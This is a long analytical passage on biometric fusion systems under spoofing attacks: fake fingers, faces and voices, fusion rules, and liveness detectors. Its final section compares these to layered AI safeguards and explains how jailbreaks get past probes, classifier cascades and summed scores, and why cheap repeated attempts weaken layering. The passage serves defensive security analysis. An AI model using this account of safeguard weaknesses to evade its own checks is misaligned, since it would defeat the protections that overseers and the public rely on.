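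Even a fake of strength 0.15 can outscore nearly all ordinary impostors if the matcher is good. Suppose that genuine fingers score 20 points higher than impostors' fingers on average, and that impostors' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average score for a fake of strength 0.15 is then 3 points above the ordinary impostors' average, and higher than 99.9 percent of their scores.

On this scale, a strength of 0.3 for a face is not comparable to 0.3 for a finger, because each is relative to its own matcher's scores. The 2011 study also used no actual fakes, so it could not show where on the scale they would fall.

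### Actual fakes against perfect ones

In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) tested face-and-fingerprint systems on several collections of actual fakes. They confirmed that faking one trait could be enough to let an impostor in, but also found that the assumption of a perfect fake could be too pessimistic.

Akhtar, a member of the team, describes experiments of this kind in his thesis. The experiments used four sets of fake fingers and three of fake faces. No public collection contained fakes of both traits from the same people, so the researchers also created virtual users by randomly pairing fingers with faces. They trained the rules on 40 percent of these users, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 25 runs. For comparison, they simulated perfect fakes of the same users' traits.

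The thesis gives exact rates for two combinations of fake faces and fingers, one more convincing than the other. The table shows the rates for the likelihood-ratio rule, with the threshold set to accept 1 percent of ordinary impostors.

| What the impostor faked | More convincing fakes | Less convincing fakes | Simulated perfect fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Finger only | 65% | 21% | 95% and 97% |
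| Both | 66% | 20% | – |

An impostor who showed his own face but used one of the better fake fingers got in about two times out of three. Even the less convincing fakes worked about one time in five, roughly 20 times as often as an impostor's own finger.

Faking the face as well raised the acceptance rate by only about one percentage point with the more convincing fakes, and not at all with the less convincing ones. If an attacker had to fake every trait to be accepted, the rates for one fake would have been close to the rate for ordinary impostors, and only the last row of the table would have shown a high rate.

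The simulation overstated the fake fingers' success rate by about half for the better set and by a factor of more than four for the other. It also understated how much a stricter threshold would help against the less convincing set. When the researchers set the threshold to accept 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors, the actual success rate of those fingers fell from 21 to 10 percent, while the simulated rate fell only from 97 to 94 percent. The stricter threshold also raised false rejections from 2.3 to 4.6 percent.

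Fake fingers score lower than genuine ones mainly because they don't reproduce every detail that the matcher compares. The gap varies. Biggio and colleagues observed in their 2016 meta-analysis that low-scoring fakes resemble impostors' own fingers, while high-scoring ones resemble genuine fingers.

The perfect-fake assumption was much closer to the truth for faces. When a fake face closely resembled the enrolled image, its scores were nearly the same as a genuine user's. These fakes still hardly helped the attacker, because the face matcher in these experiments was much weaker than the fingerprint matcher and had little influence on the decision. Fake fingers did far more damage even though they were worse copies.

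Fake faces can still be dangerous in other systems. Ling and colleagues had found that a perfect fake face got 43 percent of impostors in, at a stricter threshold and with different matchers and data. The danger of a fake therefore depends on the system as well as the fake, and testing the face matcher alone would not reveal that danger.

### Was the likelihood ratio to blame?

Other rules that combined scores had much the same weakness. With the better fake fingers and the 1 percent threshold, multiplying the two scores let in 63 percent of impostors, and a weighted sum fitted to the training data let in 65 percent. These rules also gave the fingerprint a lot of influence, so a fake finger could make up for a poor face score.

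The exception was a plain sum, which gave the two scores equal weight and accepted only 28 percent of the fake fingers. However, it accepted 16 percent of the fake faces, compared with 1 or 2 percent for the other three rules, and rejected 17 percent of genuine users, compared with about 5 percent. Equal weighting gave more influence to the face matcher, the weaker of the two, which made the rule less dependent on the fingerprint but worse at recognizing genuine users.

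The comparison also sets the same false acceptance rate for every rule and lets the false rejection rate vary. A company that could not accept turning away one genuine user in six would have to lower the plain sum's threshold, which would let in more impostors with fakes. A designer who saw only the results without fakes would still naturally choose the fitted rules.

Akhtar found that an impostor who faked both traits was less likely to pass the combined system than to pass either matcher alone with the corresponding fake, so the results above don't show that combining traits is worse than using one. The danger remained serious, though. With the likelihood-ratio rule and a threshold set so high that no ordinary impostor passed in training, the combined system accepted 0.31 percent of ordinary impostors in the test and 55 percent of those who faked both traits.

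*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) tested sum, product and Bayes rules on simulated fakes and reached a similar conclusion. The combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers. As in the earlier arithmetic, the comparison depends largely on whether the single matcher is the one the forger can fool.

The exact rates from the 2012 tests are hard to apply to a working border gate. The people whose fingers the researchers copied had cooperated, so the fakes were probably better than most criminals could obtain. The tested systems also consisted only of matchers and a fusion rule, whereas a commercial product may include liveness detection, a separate check for signs that a trait is fake. This check would stop some of the impostors counted in the tests, but Akhtar and colleagues put the average error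 rate of the best fingerprint liveness detectors of the time at about 15 percent, and these detectors also reject some genuine fingers.

Biggio and colleagues worried that assuming perfect fakes would lead designers to build overly conservative systems. A rule built to withstand perfect copies might reject honest users to prevent attacks that nobody could carry out. But the tests with actual fakes did not support returning to the old belief either. In a later survey, *Multimodal Anti-spoofing in Biometric Recognition Systems*, Fumera, Marcialis and colleagues (2014) concluded that systems with several traits need specific protection against fakes, just as single-trait systems do.

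### Checking the traits one after another

All these experiments used parallel fusion, in which the system collects every trait before it decides. Serial fusion is the biometric form of a cascade. Marcialis and Roli (2007), in *Serial fusion of fingerprint and face matchers*, were interested in this design because it could shorten the check for genuine users and require less cooperation from them. They also suggested that using several traits could discourage fraud.

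By 2012, tests of parallel systems had cast doubt on that last point, but researchers had paid much less attention to serial systems. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Roli and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat either arrangement by faking one trait, although serial fusion still offered a good compromise.

How useful a fake is depends on the order of the checks. In the two-threshold design described earlier, a perfect copy of the first trait is usually enough. If an impostor has copied only the second trait, his own first trait must score between the two thresholds before he can use the fake. That may not be difficult, because many impostors will score above the lower threshold if the first matcher is weak. The decision then depends only on the second matcher, whereas in a parallel system the impostor's poor first score would still count against him.

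For this reason, serial fusion can be even less robust than parallel fusion when the impostor fakes only the trait with the best matcher, though it can be more robust when he fakes every trait. A designer choosing between the two needs to know which attack is more likely. An impostor who knows these results will probably prefer the first, since it requires only one fake.

Wild, Radu and colleagues counted user acceptability as part of the overall case for serial fusion in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016). An airport with long queues might reasonably choose serial fusion because it is convenient for honest travellers, but the airport would still have to protect each stage against fakes.

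## Fusion rules designed for a faked input

A fake finger defeats the likelihood-ratio rule because the rule's model of impostors includes only people who use no fakes. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju, whose 2009 experiments exposed the problem, proposed adding impostors with one faked trait to the model as cases to reject. An excellent score on one trait and a poor score on another then become a warning sign.

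### Adding forgers to the impostor model

A system with two matchers can meet four kinds of impostor: those who fake nothing, those who fake only the first trait, those who fake only the second, and those who fake both. The designer gives each kind a share, *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₁₂, and the shares add up to 1. Let *p*G, *p*I and *p*F stand for how common a score is, on the matcher in question, among genuine traits, impostors' own traits and fakes. Biggio and colleagues then write the impostor term of the likelihood ratio as a mixture:

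*p*(*s*₁, *s*₂ | impostor) = *w*₀ *p*I(*s*₁) *p*I(*s*₂) + *w*₁ *p*F(*s*₁) *p*I(*s*₂) + *w*₂ *p*I(*s*₁) *p*F(*s*₂) + *w*₁₂ *p*F(*s*₁) *p*F(*s*₂)

The genuine term stays *p*G(*s*₁) × *p*G(*s*₂), since genuine users have no reason to present fakes. The formula assumes the two scores are independent once the kind of impostor is known.

The effect is easiest to see if fakes are perfect, so that *p*F equals *p*G, and nobody fakes both traits. Let *r*₁ be the first matcher's own likelihood ratio, *p*G(*s*₁) ÷ *p*I(*s*₁), and *r*₂ the second's. The old rule multiplied the two. The new one works out as

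*f* = 1 ÷ [*w*₀ ÷ (*r*₁*r*₂) + *w*₁ ÷ *r*₂ + *w*₂ ÷ *r*₁]

*f* can never exceed *r*₂ ÷ *w*₁, however high the first score is, so a perfect fake finger can no longer make up for a face that does not match.

In the earlier example of a strong fingerprint matcher and a weak face matcher, a forger with a perfect fake finger and his own face had a ratio of about 36,000 to 1 in his favour. If the designer assumes that half of impostors use no fakes, a quarter fake the finger and a quarter fake the face, the forger's ratio drops to about 0.54. Even if the designer expects only one impostor in 1,000 to fake each trait, it drops to about 135, while a typical genuine user still gets more than 7,000. The change also lowers the ratio for some genuine users. A traveller with a good fingerprint and a bad photograph produces the same two scores as the forger, so she gets the same ratio.

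For two equally good matchers, the new rule behaves much like a veto. In the two-matcher example with 2 percent false refusals, it would accept just under 5 percent of impostors with one perfect fake, compared with 22 percent for summed scores. But it would accept about 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors instead of 0.016 percent.

The designer still has to choose the shares. Rodrigues and colleagues derived them from the probability *r* that an impostor attempts any fake at all, spread evenly over the possible combinations of traits, and a "level of security" *c* for each matcher, the probability that an attempted fake fails. With two matchers, the share of impostors who succeed in faking only the first trait is

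*w*₁ = (*r* ÷ 3)(1 − *c*₁)(1 + *c*₂)

The last factor is included because some of these impostors tried to fake both traits and failed on the second. If 30 percent of impostors attempt a fake and half of all fakes fail, *w*₁ is 7.5 percent. Nobody knows these numbers for a border gate that has not yet opened, so the values the designer chooses reflect how worried they are about fakes.

### A model of imperfect fakes

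The mixture also requires *p*F, the distribution of fake scores. The 2009 rule, which Biggio and colleagues call the extended likelihood ratio, sets *p*F equal to the distribution of genuine scores and so assumes perfect fakes. Another version, which they call the uniform likelihood ratio, treats every fake score as equally likely and is meant for designers who know nothing about future fakes. Neither distribution matches the fakes that the same group had measured.

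Their 2016 model makes each fake score a blend:

*S*F = *α* *S*G + (1 − *α*) *S*I

To simulate one fake, the designer randomly draws a genuine score *S*G, an impostor score *S*I and a blending weight *α* between 0 and 1. The fake score lies a fraction *α* of the way from the impostor score to the genuine score, so a genuine score of 0.9, an impostor score of 0.1 and an *α* of 0.25 give a fake score of 0.3. The designer draws the weight from a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, and chooses its mean and standard deviation. The mean is the fraction of the way from the average impostor score to the average genuine score at which the average fake score lies.

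An earlier version of the model used one fixed *α* for all fakes of a given quality, much like the "fake strength" in the 2011 simulations. It could not reproduce the wide spread of scores among fake fingers, but letting *α* vary from fake to fake solved this. Biggio and colleagues fitted the model to nine collections of fakes. For the most convincing group of fake fingers, *α* averaged 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so about 36 percent of them lay more than halfway to genuine. For the most convincing fake faces, it averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

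The fitted values depended mostly on how the fakes were made, and much less on the sensor, the matcher or the people involved. This is the model's main practical advantage, because a designer can combine the values for a known kind of fake with genuine and impostor scores from a new system, and estimate how well that system would resist such fakes without making any fake fingers.

The designer can also vary the mean and standard deviation to predict a range of error rates for unseen fakes. When Biggio and colleagues tried two new collections, the results almost always fell within that range. The test was easy to pass, because the range extended from fakes no better than an impostor's own trait to perfect ones.

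### Ten rules against new fakes

The same paper's comparison of fusion rules is more informative. It used fingerprints from a 2015 liveness competition and face videos from CASIA, a Chinese collection. Each dataset covered 50 people and included fakes that had not been used to fit the model. Biggio and colleagues treated every finger as a separate user and paired fingers with faces at random to create virtual users. They made five sets of pairings and split each one five times, training on 40 percent of the virtual users and testing on the rest, for 25 runs in total. They set each rule's threshold to refuse 2 percent of genuine users.

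Six of the ten rules did not account for fakes. They were the sum, the product and the minimum of the two scores, a weighted sum fitted to the training data, the ordinary likelihood ratio, and a support vector machine, which is a classifier that learns a boundary (here a curved one) between two sets of examples. The four that did account for fakes included the extended and uniform likelihood ratios. The other two used the blended fake scores, with the values for the most convincing fakes, one in a likelihood ratio and the other in the training data of a support vector machine.

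The table gives the average percentage of impostors accepted, with the standard deviation across runs for the fakes. The last column is the global false acceptance rate if half of impostors use no fakes, a quarter fake the finger and a quarter fake the face. The four rules that allowed for fakes used the same proportions.

| Rule | No fake | Fake finger | Fake face | Global rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
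| Sum | 0.0 | 23.2 ± 14.4 | 15.3 ± 14.0 | 9.6 |
| Fitted weighted sum | 0.0 | 25.8 ± 16.2 | 13.2 ± 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Product | 0.0 | 23.4 ± 15.9 | 4.9 ± 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Minimum | 3.8 | 53.5 ± 25.6 | 9.3 ± 13.8 | 17.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0 | 37.8 ± 21.6 | 3.1 ± 4.6 | 10.2 |
| Support vector machine | 0.0 | 42.0 ± 20.6 | 5.5 ± 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 49.8 ± 28.3 | 4.0 ± 7.4 | 13.7 |
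| Uniform likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 47.4 ± 27.2 | 5.2 ± 8.1 | 13.2 |
| Likelihood ratio with blended fakes | 0.1 | 31.9 ± 26.5 | 3.3 ± 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Support vector machine with blended fakes | 0.0 | 17.9 ± 12.2 | 19.1 ± 29.5 | 9.3 |

The two older repairs made matters worse. The extended likelihood ratio accepted half of the fake fingers, compared with 38 percent for the rule it was meant to improve, and was the only one of the four secure rules to accept noticeably more ordinary impostors. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that fakes are perfect. If a fake finger scores exactly like a genuine one, the finger score gives no evidence of whether the finger is fake, so it cancels out of that part of the mixture and leaves only the face score. Actual fake fingers scored lower than genuine ones, but the extended rule ignored this evidence and relied on the face matcher, the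 weaker of the two. Putting blended fakes into the same formula restored the evidence and reduced the acceptance rate for fake fingers to 32 percent.

The support vector machine trained on blended fakes had the lowest rate for fake fingers and the highest for fake faces. Its training used fake faces with an *α* of 0.91, much better than the CASIA fakes, which averaged only 0.33. Against simulated fakes of the quality it was trained for, it was the best of the ten for both traits, with a global rate of 14.0 percent, ahead of the product at 17.1.

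The product rule did best overall against the actual fakes, although nobody had designed it to resist them. Biggio and colleagues explain this by the shape of each rule's boundary on a plot with one score on each axis. Genuine users cluster where both scores are high and ordinary impostors where both are low, while the two corners with one high and one low score are nearly empty. A rule trained only to separate the two clusters can draw its boundary around the impostors and accept everything else, including the corners where a forger with one fake lands. A safer rule draws its boundary around the genuine users. The product happens to do this because one score near zero makes the whole product small, but it would not do so for every pair of matchers. A trained rule can adapt its boundary to the matchers it has.

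The standard deviations are too large for fine distinctions between the rules. The gap between 17.9 percent for the best trained rule and 23.2 percent for a plain sum is less than half the standard deviation of either, and the 25 runs reused the same people and the same fakes, so they were far from 25 independent tests. A rate cannot fall below zero, so a figure like 19.1 ± 29.5 must come from many runs that let in few fake faces and some that let in a great many. A company that installed this rule at a single site could get either result. The minimum rule's poor performance is easier to distinguish, because its average is 30 points above the sum's.

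### Why a veto did worst

The minimum rule accepts a traveller only if the lower of her two scores reaches the threshold. It accepted 53.5 percent of fake fingers, more than any other rule, even though a rule that rejects on one low score ought to be the hardest to beat with one fake. It also accepted 3.8 percent of impostors who had faked nothing.

Biggio and colleagues point to the limit on false refusals. The minimum rule applies one threshold to both matchers, so a genuine user can be refused by failing on either. The designer therefore has to lower the threshold until 98 percent of genuine users clear it on both. The weaker matcher determines how low the threshold must go, and the same lenient threshold then applies to the stronger matcher.

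The matchers from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Impostors' scores follow Normal(0, 1) on both matchers, while genuine users' scores follow Normal(5, 1) for fingers and Normal(2, 1) for faces. Refusing only 2 percent of genuine users requires lowering the shared threshold to about −0.05. At that threshold, more than half of impostors pass the fingerprint check with their own fingers, and about 27 percent pass both checks without faking anything. A fake finger that scores 1.6 on average, about a third of the way from the impostor mean to the genuine mean, passes the fingerprint check 95 percent of the time, and an impostor using it passes both checks about half the time.

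If each matcher has its own threshold, set so that the fingerprint matcher refuses 0.5 percent of genuine users and the face matcher 1.5 percent, the fingerprint threshold rises to 2.42. Ordinary impostors then get in 0.4 percent of the time and those with the same fake finger about 12 percent of the time, with no more false refusals than before. A perfect fake would still work more than half the time, because only the weak face matcher could stop it.

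Biggio and colleagues' ten rules did not include a veto with a separate threshold for each matcher, so the 53.5 percent does not show how vetoes perform in general. When the two matchers are equally good, a shared threshold has no disadvantage, and the veto in the earlier arithmetic let in about a fifth as many forgers as summed scores did.

### Ignoring the score that stands out

A system that collects more than two samples can also look for a score that differs from the rest. An impostor who fakes one finger but presents his own face and other fingers will get one high score and several low ones. Wild and colleagues built a rule on this idea and tested it on a system that checks four fingers and a face.

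The median filter finds the median of the scores, discards any score further from it than a distance *φ*, and averages the rest. For example, the scores 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.95 have an average of 0.4 and a median of 0.3. With *φ* set to 0.3, the filter discards the 0.95, and the other four average about 0.26. With a very large *φ*, the filter discards nothing and gives the same result as the sum rule, while with a very small *φ* it keeps only the median. The filter also discards unusually low scores, which helps a genuine user with one dry finger.

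A fuller version adds a liveness score, a detector's estimate of how likely a sample is to be real. Each sample becomes a point on a plot of match score against liveness. The filter finds the geometric median (or 1-median), the point with the smallest total distance to all five points, and drops the samples far from it. A trained formula then turns the average of the remaining points into a decision.

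Wild and colleagues built 85 virtual people from existing collections and replaced between zero and five of each impostor's samples with actual fakes, chosen at random. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses people equally often.

| Samples faked, out of five | Sum | Median | Filter on match scores (small *φ*) | Filter with liveness scores |
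|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.42% | 0% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 2.32% | 0.87% | 1.03% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 5.71% | 1.20% | 2.04% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 7.52% | 3.91% | 3.50% | 1.39% |
| 5 | 12.24% | 10.03% | 9.53% | 1.81% |

The median works well while the fakes are a minority. Its error more than triples when the number of fakes rises from two to three, since the fakes are then the majority and the impostor's own traits look like the outliers. Only the version with liveness scores keeps its error low throughout, because a sample that matches well can still look fake.

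With no attack, that version made errors in 0.47 percent of cases and the sum made none. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that the sum's result is partly due to the small number of people and the five samples per attempt, so the true difference is uncertain. The filter on match scores alone also made no errors without an attack, and it cut the one-fake error by more than half.

These error rates make every rule look better than it would in use, because each row's equal error rate depends on a threshold chosen for that attack, while a working system has only one threshold. The method is also of no use to a gate that checks one face and one finger, since the median of two scores is their average.

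### What a liveness detector costs

Median filtering uses liveness as one more piece of evidence. A more obvious approach is to reject anyone whose sample looks fake to the detector. Wild and colleagues simulated this on their five-sample system and got an equal error rate of about 22 percent, which was worse than summing the scores when all five samples were faked. The rate was high because false alarms added up across the samples. If each of five detectors independently flags 5 percent of live samples as fake, 23 percent of genuine users will have at least one sample flagged.

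With one fingerprint the problem is smaller but does not disappear. Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection*, worked out what happens when a liveness detector and a matcher must both accept:

- genuine users accepted = matcher's rate × (1 − share of live fingers the detector flags)
- ordinary impostors accepted = matcher's rate × (1 − share of live fingers the detector flags)
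- impostors with fakes accepted = matcher's rate × share of fakes the detector misses

The average detector in the 2017 and 2019 rounds of the same competition series misjudged about 10 percent of live fingers and 10 percent of fakes. Adding such a detector to a matcher that accepts 98 percent of genuine users and 50 percent of fakes would cut the share of fakes accepted to 5 percent, but would also cut the share of genuine users accepted to 88 percent. If the matcher's threshold stays fixed, adding a detector can only lower the share of genuine users accepted.

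The formulas assume that the detector's mistakes are independent of the matcher's, so the fakes that match best are no more likely than others to fool the detector. Micheletto and colleagues tested this assumption on the detectors entered in both rounds. The predicted rates were on average within one percentage point of the measured ones, and the largest error was just under two points.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on what share of impostors use fakes. When Micheletto and colleagues set it to miss only 1 percent of fakes, they recommended it only if more than half of impostors used them, because otherwise it turned away too many genuine users for the protection it gave. When they set it to flag only 1 percent of live fingers, it still stopped many fakes and turned away few additional genuine users when there were no fakes. On one of the three sensors, the setting that missed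 only 1 percent of fakes turned away especially many genuine users, perhaps because the sensor's small surface did not capture the edges of the finger, where a fake is easier to spot.

Fusing the two scores can work better than giving a separate verdict on each, because fakes tend to have lower match scores, so a low match score is some evidence of a fake. Wild and colleagues used this evidence to reduce their fingerprint detector's equal error rate from 18.4 to 13.9 percent. This gain is compatible with the independence that Micheletto and colleagues found, because it comes from the difference between fakes and real fingers, while their finding concerns differences among fakes.

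Singh and colleagues describe several other ways of combining a detector with a matcher, including networks that model how liveness scores and match scores affect each other. They found that researchers had mostly studied one trait at a time, and called for spoof detection designed for systems in which one trait is easier to fake than another.

### Recent work on faked voices

Much of the recent work on this kind of fusion concerns voices, which software can now imitate easily. A speaker matcher scores how closely a recording resembles the claimed person's voice, and a separate detector scores how likely it is that a human produced it. A good imitation gets a high score from the matcher, which can offset a low score from the detector when the two are added.

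Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, start from the same repair as the face-and-finger researchers, a likelihood ratio whose impostor term mixes ordinary impostors with fakes. Let *ℓ*₁ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the claimed speaker and another person, *ℓ*₂ the same between the claimed speaker and a fake, and *ρ* the share of impostors who use fakes. The combined score is

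*s* = −log[(1 − *ρ*)e^(−*ℓ*₁) + *ρ*e^(−*ℓ*₂)]

For an imitation with *ℓ*₁ = 10 and *ℓ*₂ = −3, adding the two gives 7, a confident acceptance. With *ρ* = 0.5, the formula gives about −2.3, because the result depends mostly on the lower value.

On the development part of ASVspoof 5, a large collection of real and faked speech, this change reduced the equal error rate from 26.8 to 17.8 percent for fakes and from 2.2 to 1.7 percent for ordinary impostors. There was no trade-off between the two here, because the original sum was a poor way to combine two detectors that do different jobs.

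Kurnaz and colleagues next trained the two components together to minimise a weighted total of all three kinds of error. On new recordings, which included types of attack absent from the training data, the error rate for fakes fell from 11.9 to 7.6 percent, but the rate for ordinary impostors nearly doubled, from 4.2 to 8.0 percent. They attribute this trade-off to their decision to treat accepting a fake as twice as serious as accepting an ordinary impostor. A bank that receives few faked calls might prefer the earlier system.

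All of these formulas need calibrated scores. A raw detector score of 3 might correspond to odds of 20 to 1 or 2 to 1, so a mixture formula will give it the wrong weight until somebody calibrates it. *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge* (2025) reports that calibrating the detector separately before fusion made no difference to the final error cost if the designers also calibrated the combined score, though the result might differ on harder data.

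### Letting users leave out a trait

Multibiometric systems often let people skip a trait they cannot present, such as a fingerprint when a hand is injured. This option can defeat fusion rules designed for a faked input. Systems that use an ordinary likelihood ratio commonly count a missing trait as neutral evidence. *Flexibility Has a Price* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Murakami's research group had already noticed that an impostor can exploit this by presenting only the traits that count in his favour. A forger with a good fake finger could withhold his own face, so that the mixture rule would have no poor face score to count against him.

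Wang and colleagues measured how many more ordinary impostors get in when users can choose which traits to present. They did not test fakes. In their first collection, of faces, irises and hands, a user could present any of seven combinations. The weakest combination alone accepted 1.21 percent of impostors. An impostor who could try all seven with the same samples got in 4.42 percent of the time, because the combinations accepted partly different people. In a second collection, of faces and voices, the increase was much smaller, and there were too few people to be sure of it.

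They propose choosing the permitted combinations of traits, their thresholds and the number of attempts together, so that the total risk stays under a set limit and people who lack a trait can still get in. Their search may find no policy that meets both demands. Accounting for fakes makes this harder, because each combination that includes a forgeable trait needs enough other evidence to stop a forger, and a forgeable trait used alone has no other evidence to support it.

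## What carries over from biometrics to AI safeguards, and what does not

The biometric experiments matter to an AI company only if its safeguards can fail for the same reasons. Some of those reasons do apply, and researchers had a common method for studying them before chatbots had filters.

### One framework for spoofs, spam and network intrusions

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; journal version 2014) applies a single method to biometric checks, spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Each of these systems sorts inputs into legitimate and malicious ones, and each faces attackers who alter malicious inputs to get them accepted.

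Designers normally test a classifier on data they collected while building it. The result is a good forecast only if later inputs resemble that data, and attackers make sure that they don't. Under the framework, the designer therefore describes an attacker before running the test: his goal, what he knows about the system, what he can change, and the strategy that follows from these. The designer then supposes that attackers manipulate a share *q* of the malicious inputs and leave the rest as they were:

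malicious inputs = *q* × manipulated + (1 − *q*) × unmanipulated

An ordinary test sets *q*, the share of malicious inputs that come from someone trying to beat the classifier, to 0. Biggio and colleagues set it to 1 in their biometric and spam examples. The first two columns of the table summarise those examples, and the last applies the same headings to an AI pipeline.

| | Faked trait | Spam email | Jailbreak |
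|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pass as one particular person | Get as much spam delivered as possible | Get a harmful answer good enough to use |
| Knowledge | The person's identity and the traits checked | The whole filter, including the weight of every word | From the replies alone to, in some tests, the classifiers' verdicts |
| Capability | Fake one trait | Change a limited number of words | Reword the whole request and send it again |
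| Strategy | Present the best fake available | Change the words that count most | Search for a wording that passes every check |

An ordinary test would have missed the weakness in all three examples. Eight spam filters did about equally well on unaltered email but differed widely once a spammer changed words. With 30 to 50 changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. A face-and-fingerprint system set to accept 0.1 percent of ordinary impostors accepted 10 percent of impostors with a perfect fake face and about 70 percent of those with a perfect fake finger. In the intrusion detection example, the attacker added misleading traffic to the training data. The setting that did slightly better in the ordinary test did worse when such traffic made up only about 1 percent of the data.

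Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by the same group when they treat a stack of AI safeguards as a combination of classifiers, so the comparison has precedent. The comparison justifies borrowing the testing method, but not the error rates. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the data used and that their framework gives only high-level guidance on simulating an attack in a particular application.

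### What carries over

The fusion rule matters for AI safeguards as it does for biometrics, because its effect follows from arithmetic. If a system adds its scores, a good score makes up for a bad one, whether the scores come from a fingerprint matcher or a probe. How much this helps an attacker on a particular AI system depends on the scores that actual attacks receive, which have to be measured.

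There is direct evidence in both fields that tests on ordinary impostors are a poor measure of security against attackers. Mohan (2018), in *Better Biometrics in Android P*, explained that Google had stopped relying on false acceptance and false rejection rates alone to judge how safely a phone unlocks, because neither accounts for an active attacker. Google added measures of how often a phone accepts a recording or an imitation of its owner, and called an unlocking method strong only if these rates were 7 percent or lower.

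On the AI side, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that looked good by ordinary standards, scoring a harmful prompt as more dangerous than a harmless one about 93 percent of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts an attacker had optimised against it, because the attack had moved their scores into the range the probe gave harmless prompts. The likelihood-ratio rule failed against fake fingers in the same way.

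The limit on false refusals also carries over. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which made it less practical to deploy, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But a company chooses this limit and can raise it when the danger grows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful hacking activity than those on earlier models, but also hinder harmless users to some extent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it expected the next model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

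Better training can also ease the trade-off, much as a better matcher does at a border gate. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.5 gave unsafe responses to 4.2 percent of the most severe prompts and wrongly refused 8.3 percent of harmless ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 0.2 and 2.2 percent.

Designers in both fields have found ways to make a refusal less disruptive. Google let a weak face check unlock a phone but not authorise payments. OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model, and gives vetted researchers wider access. Honest users then lose less when a safeguard wrongly blocks them, so designers can set a stricter threshold for the most dangerous uses.

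### Separate traits and shared text

A fake finger changes the fingerprint matcher's input but not the face matcher's. The simulated attacks relied on this separation, and many of the experiments used virtual users, created by pairing faces and fingerprints at random, which made the two traits independent by construction.

An attacker cannot fake the input to only one layer of an AI pipeline. Every layer processes either the request itself or something the model produces from it, so rewording the request can change all their results at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that even safeguards with no shared training data can have the model they surround in common, so an input that pushes the model away from its usual safe behaviour may also cause errors in the layers that depend on that behaviour.

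This should make layering weaker than the biometric results suggest, since an attacker may defeat several layers with the same work. But a forger can improve a fake finger without making his mask worse, while an attacker on an AI system needs a single text that gets past every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a filter that blocks unnatural-looking text. An attacker can get past it by writing fluently, but fluent writing does not hide the request's meaning from a classifier that judges meaning. There may be far fewer wordings that pass every layer than the success rates against each layer suggest.

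Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Measurements so far suggest that the layers tend to fail on the same requests, though Alotaibi and Ahmed found that much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological requests separately from training its classifiers, and says this is meant to make their errors less alike. That may help, although the models and classifiers still have to judge the same words.

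Identity checks are the closest AI equivalent to a second biometric trait. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking and biology capabilities for people and organisations it has vetted. An outsider cannot get this access by rewording a request, but would need a false or stolen identity, which takes different skills to obtain. OpenAI lists compromised accounts of trusted users among the threats it plans for.

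### Vetoes and sums

Most of the biometric experiments tested systems that combined scores, whereas in many AI pipelines the model can refuse on its own and a separate classifier can also block the answer. In the two-matcher example, this kind of veto cut the success rate of one perfect fake from 22 to 4.6 percent. Layering should therefore work better for AI in this respect than the biometric results suggest. The companies' descriptions establish that their systems contain vetoes, but the size of the benefit is inferred from the calculation in the example.

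The contrast is less clear inside the monitoring systems. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, classifiers that read the model's activations can pause an answer, but a separate check must confirm the danger before the system blocks it. The system also scans all conversations with several fast classifiers. If any of them detects biology or hacking, it passes the conversation to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether to block. This scan is a cascade, so an attacker can evade it by fooling either all the fast classifiers or the reasoning model. However, the attacker must also get past the model's own training, which acts as a veto.

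Anthropic's system combines a cascade with a summed score, and Cunningham and colleagues use the same probe in both. An attacker who can lower the probe's score therefore gains an advantage against both the cascade and the sum. The biometric findings on summed scores and cascades apply directly to such a system, although the model may still refuse by itself.

### The price of another attempt

A forger has to make a separate physical object for each person he imitates, and it has to work at a sensor. Biggio and colleagues note that this takes no advanced technical skill. The fingerprint collections in their meta-analysis contained between 3 and 20 fakes per person. In their framework, the forger also gets no feedback from the system on how close he came.

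An attacker can change a request to an AI model with almost no effort or money. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues evaluated, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks against GPT-5.6. An AI attacker is in this respect more like a spammer than a forger, because he can keep revising a text. If he finds a universal jailbreak, he can use it for many requests or give it to other people at no cost.

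Layering protects AI systems less than the biometric results suggest, because attackers can easily make many attempts. A spoof acceptance rate is an average over the fakes that researchers happened to have, but an attacker who can try thousands of wordings needs only the best one to work. Attackers' ability to search on this scale is well documented. How much protection each added layer loses as a result is less clear, because most such tests target the whole system and don't repeat the search with one layer removed.

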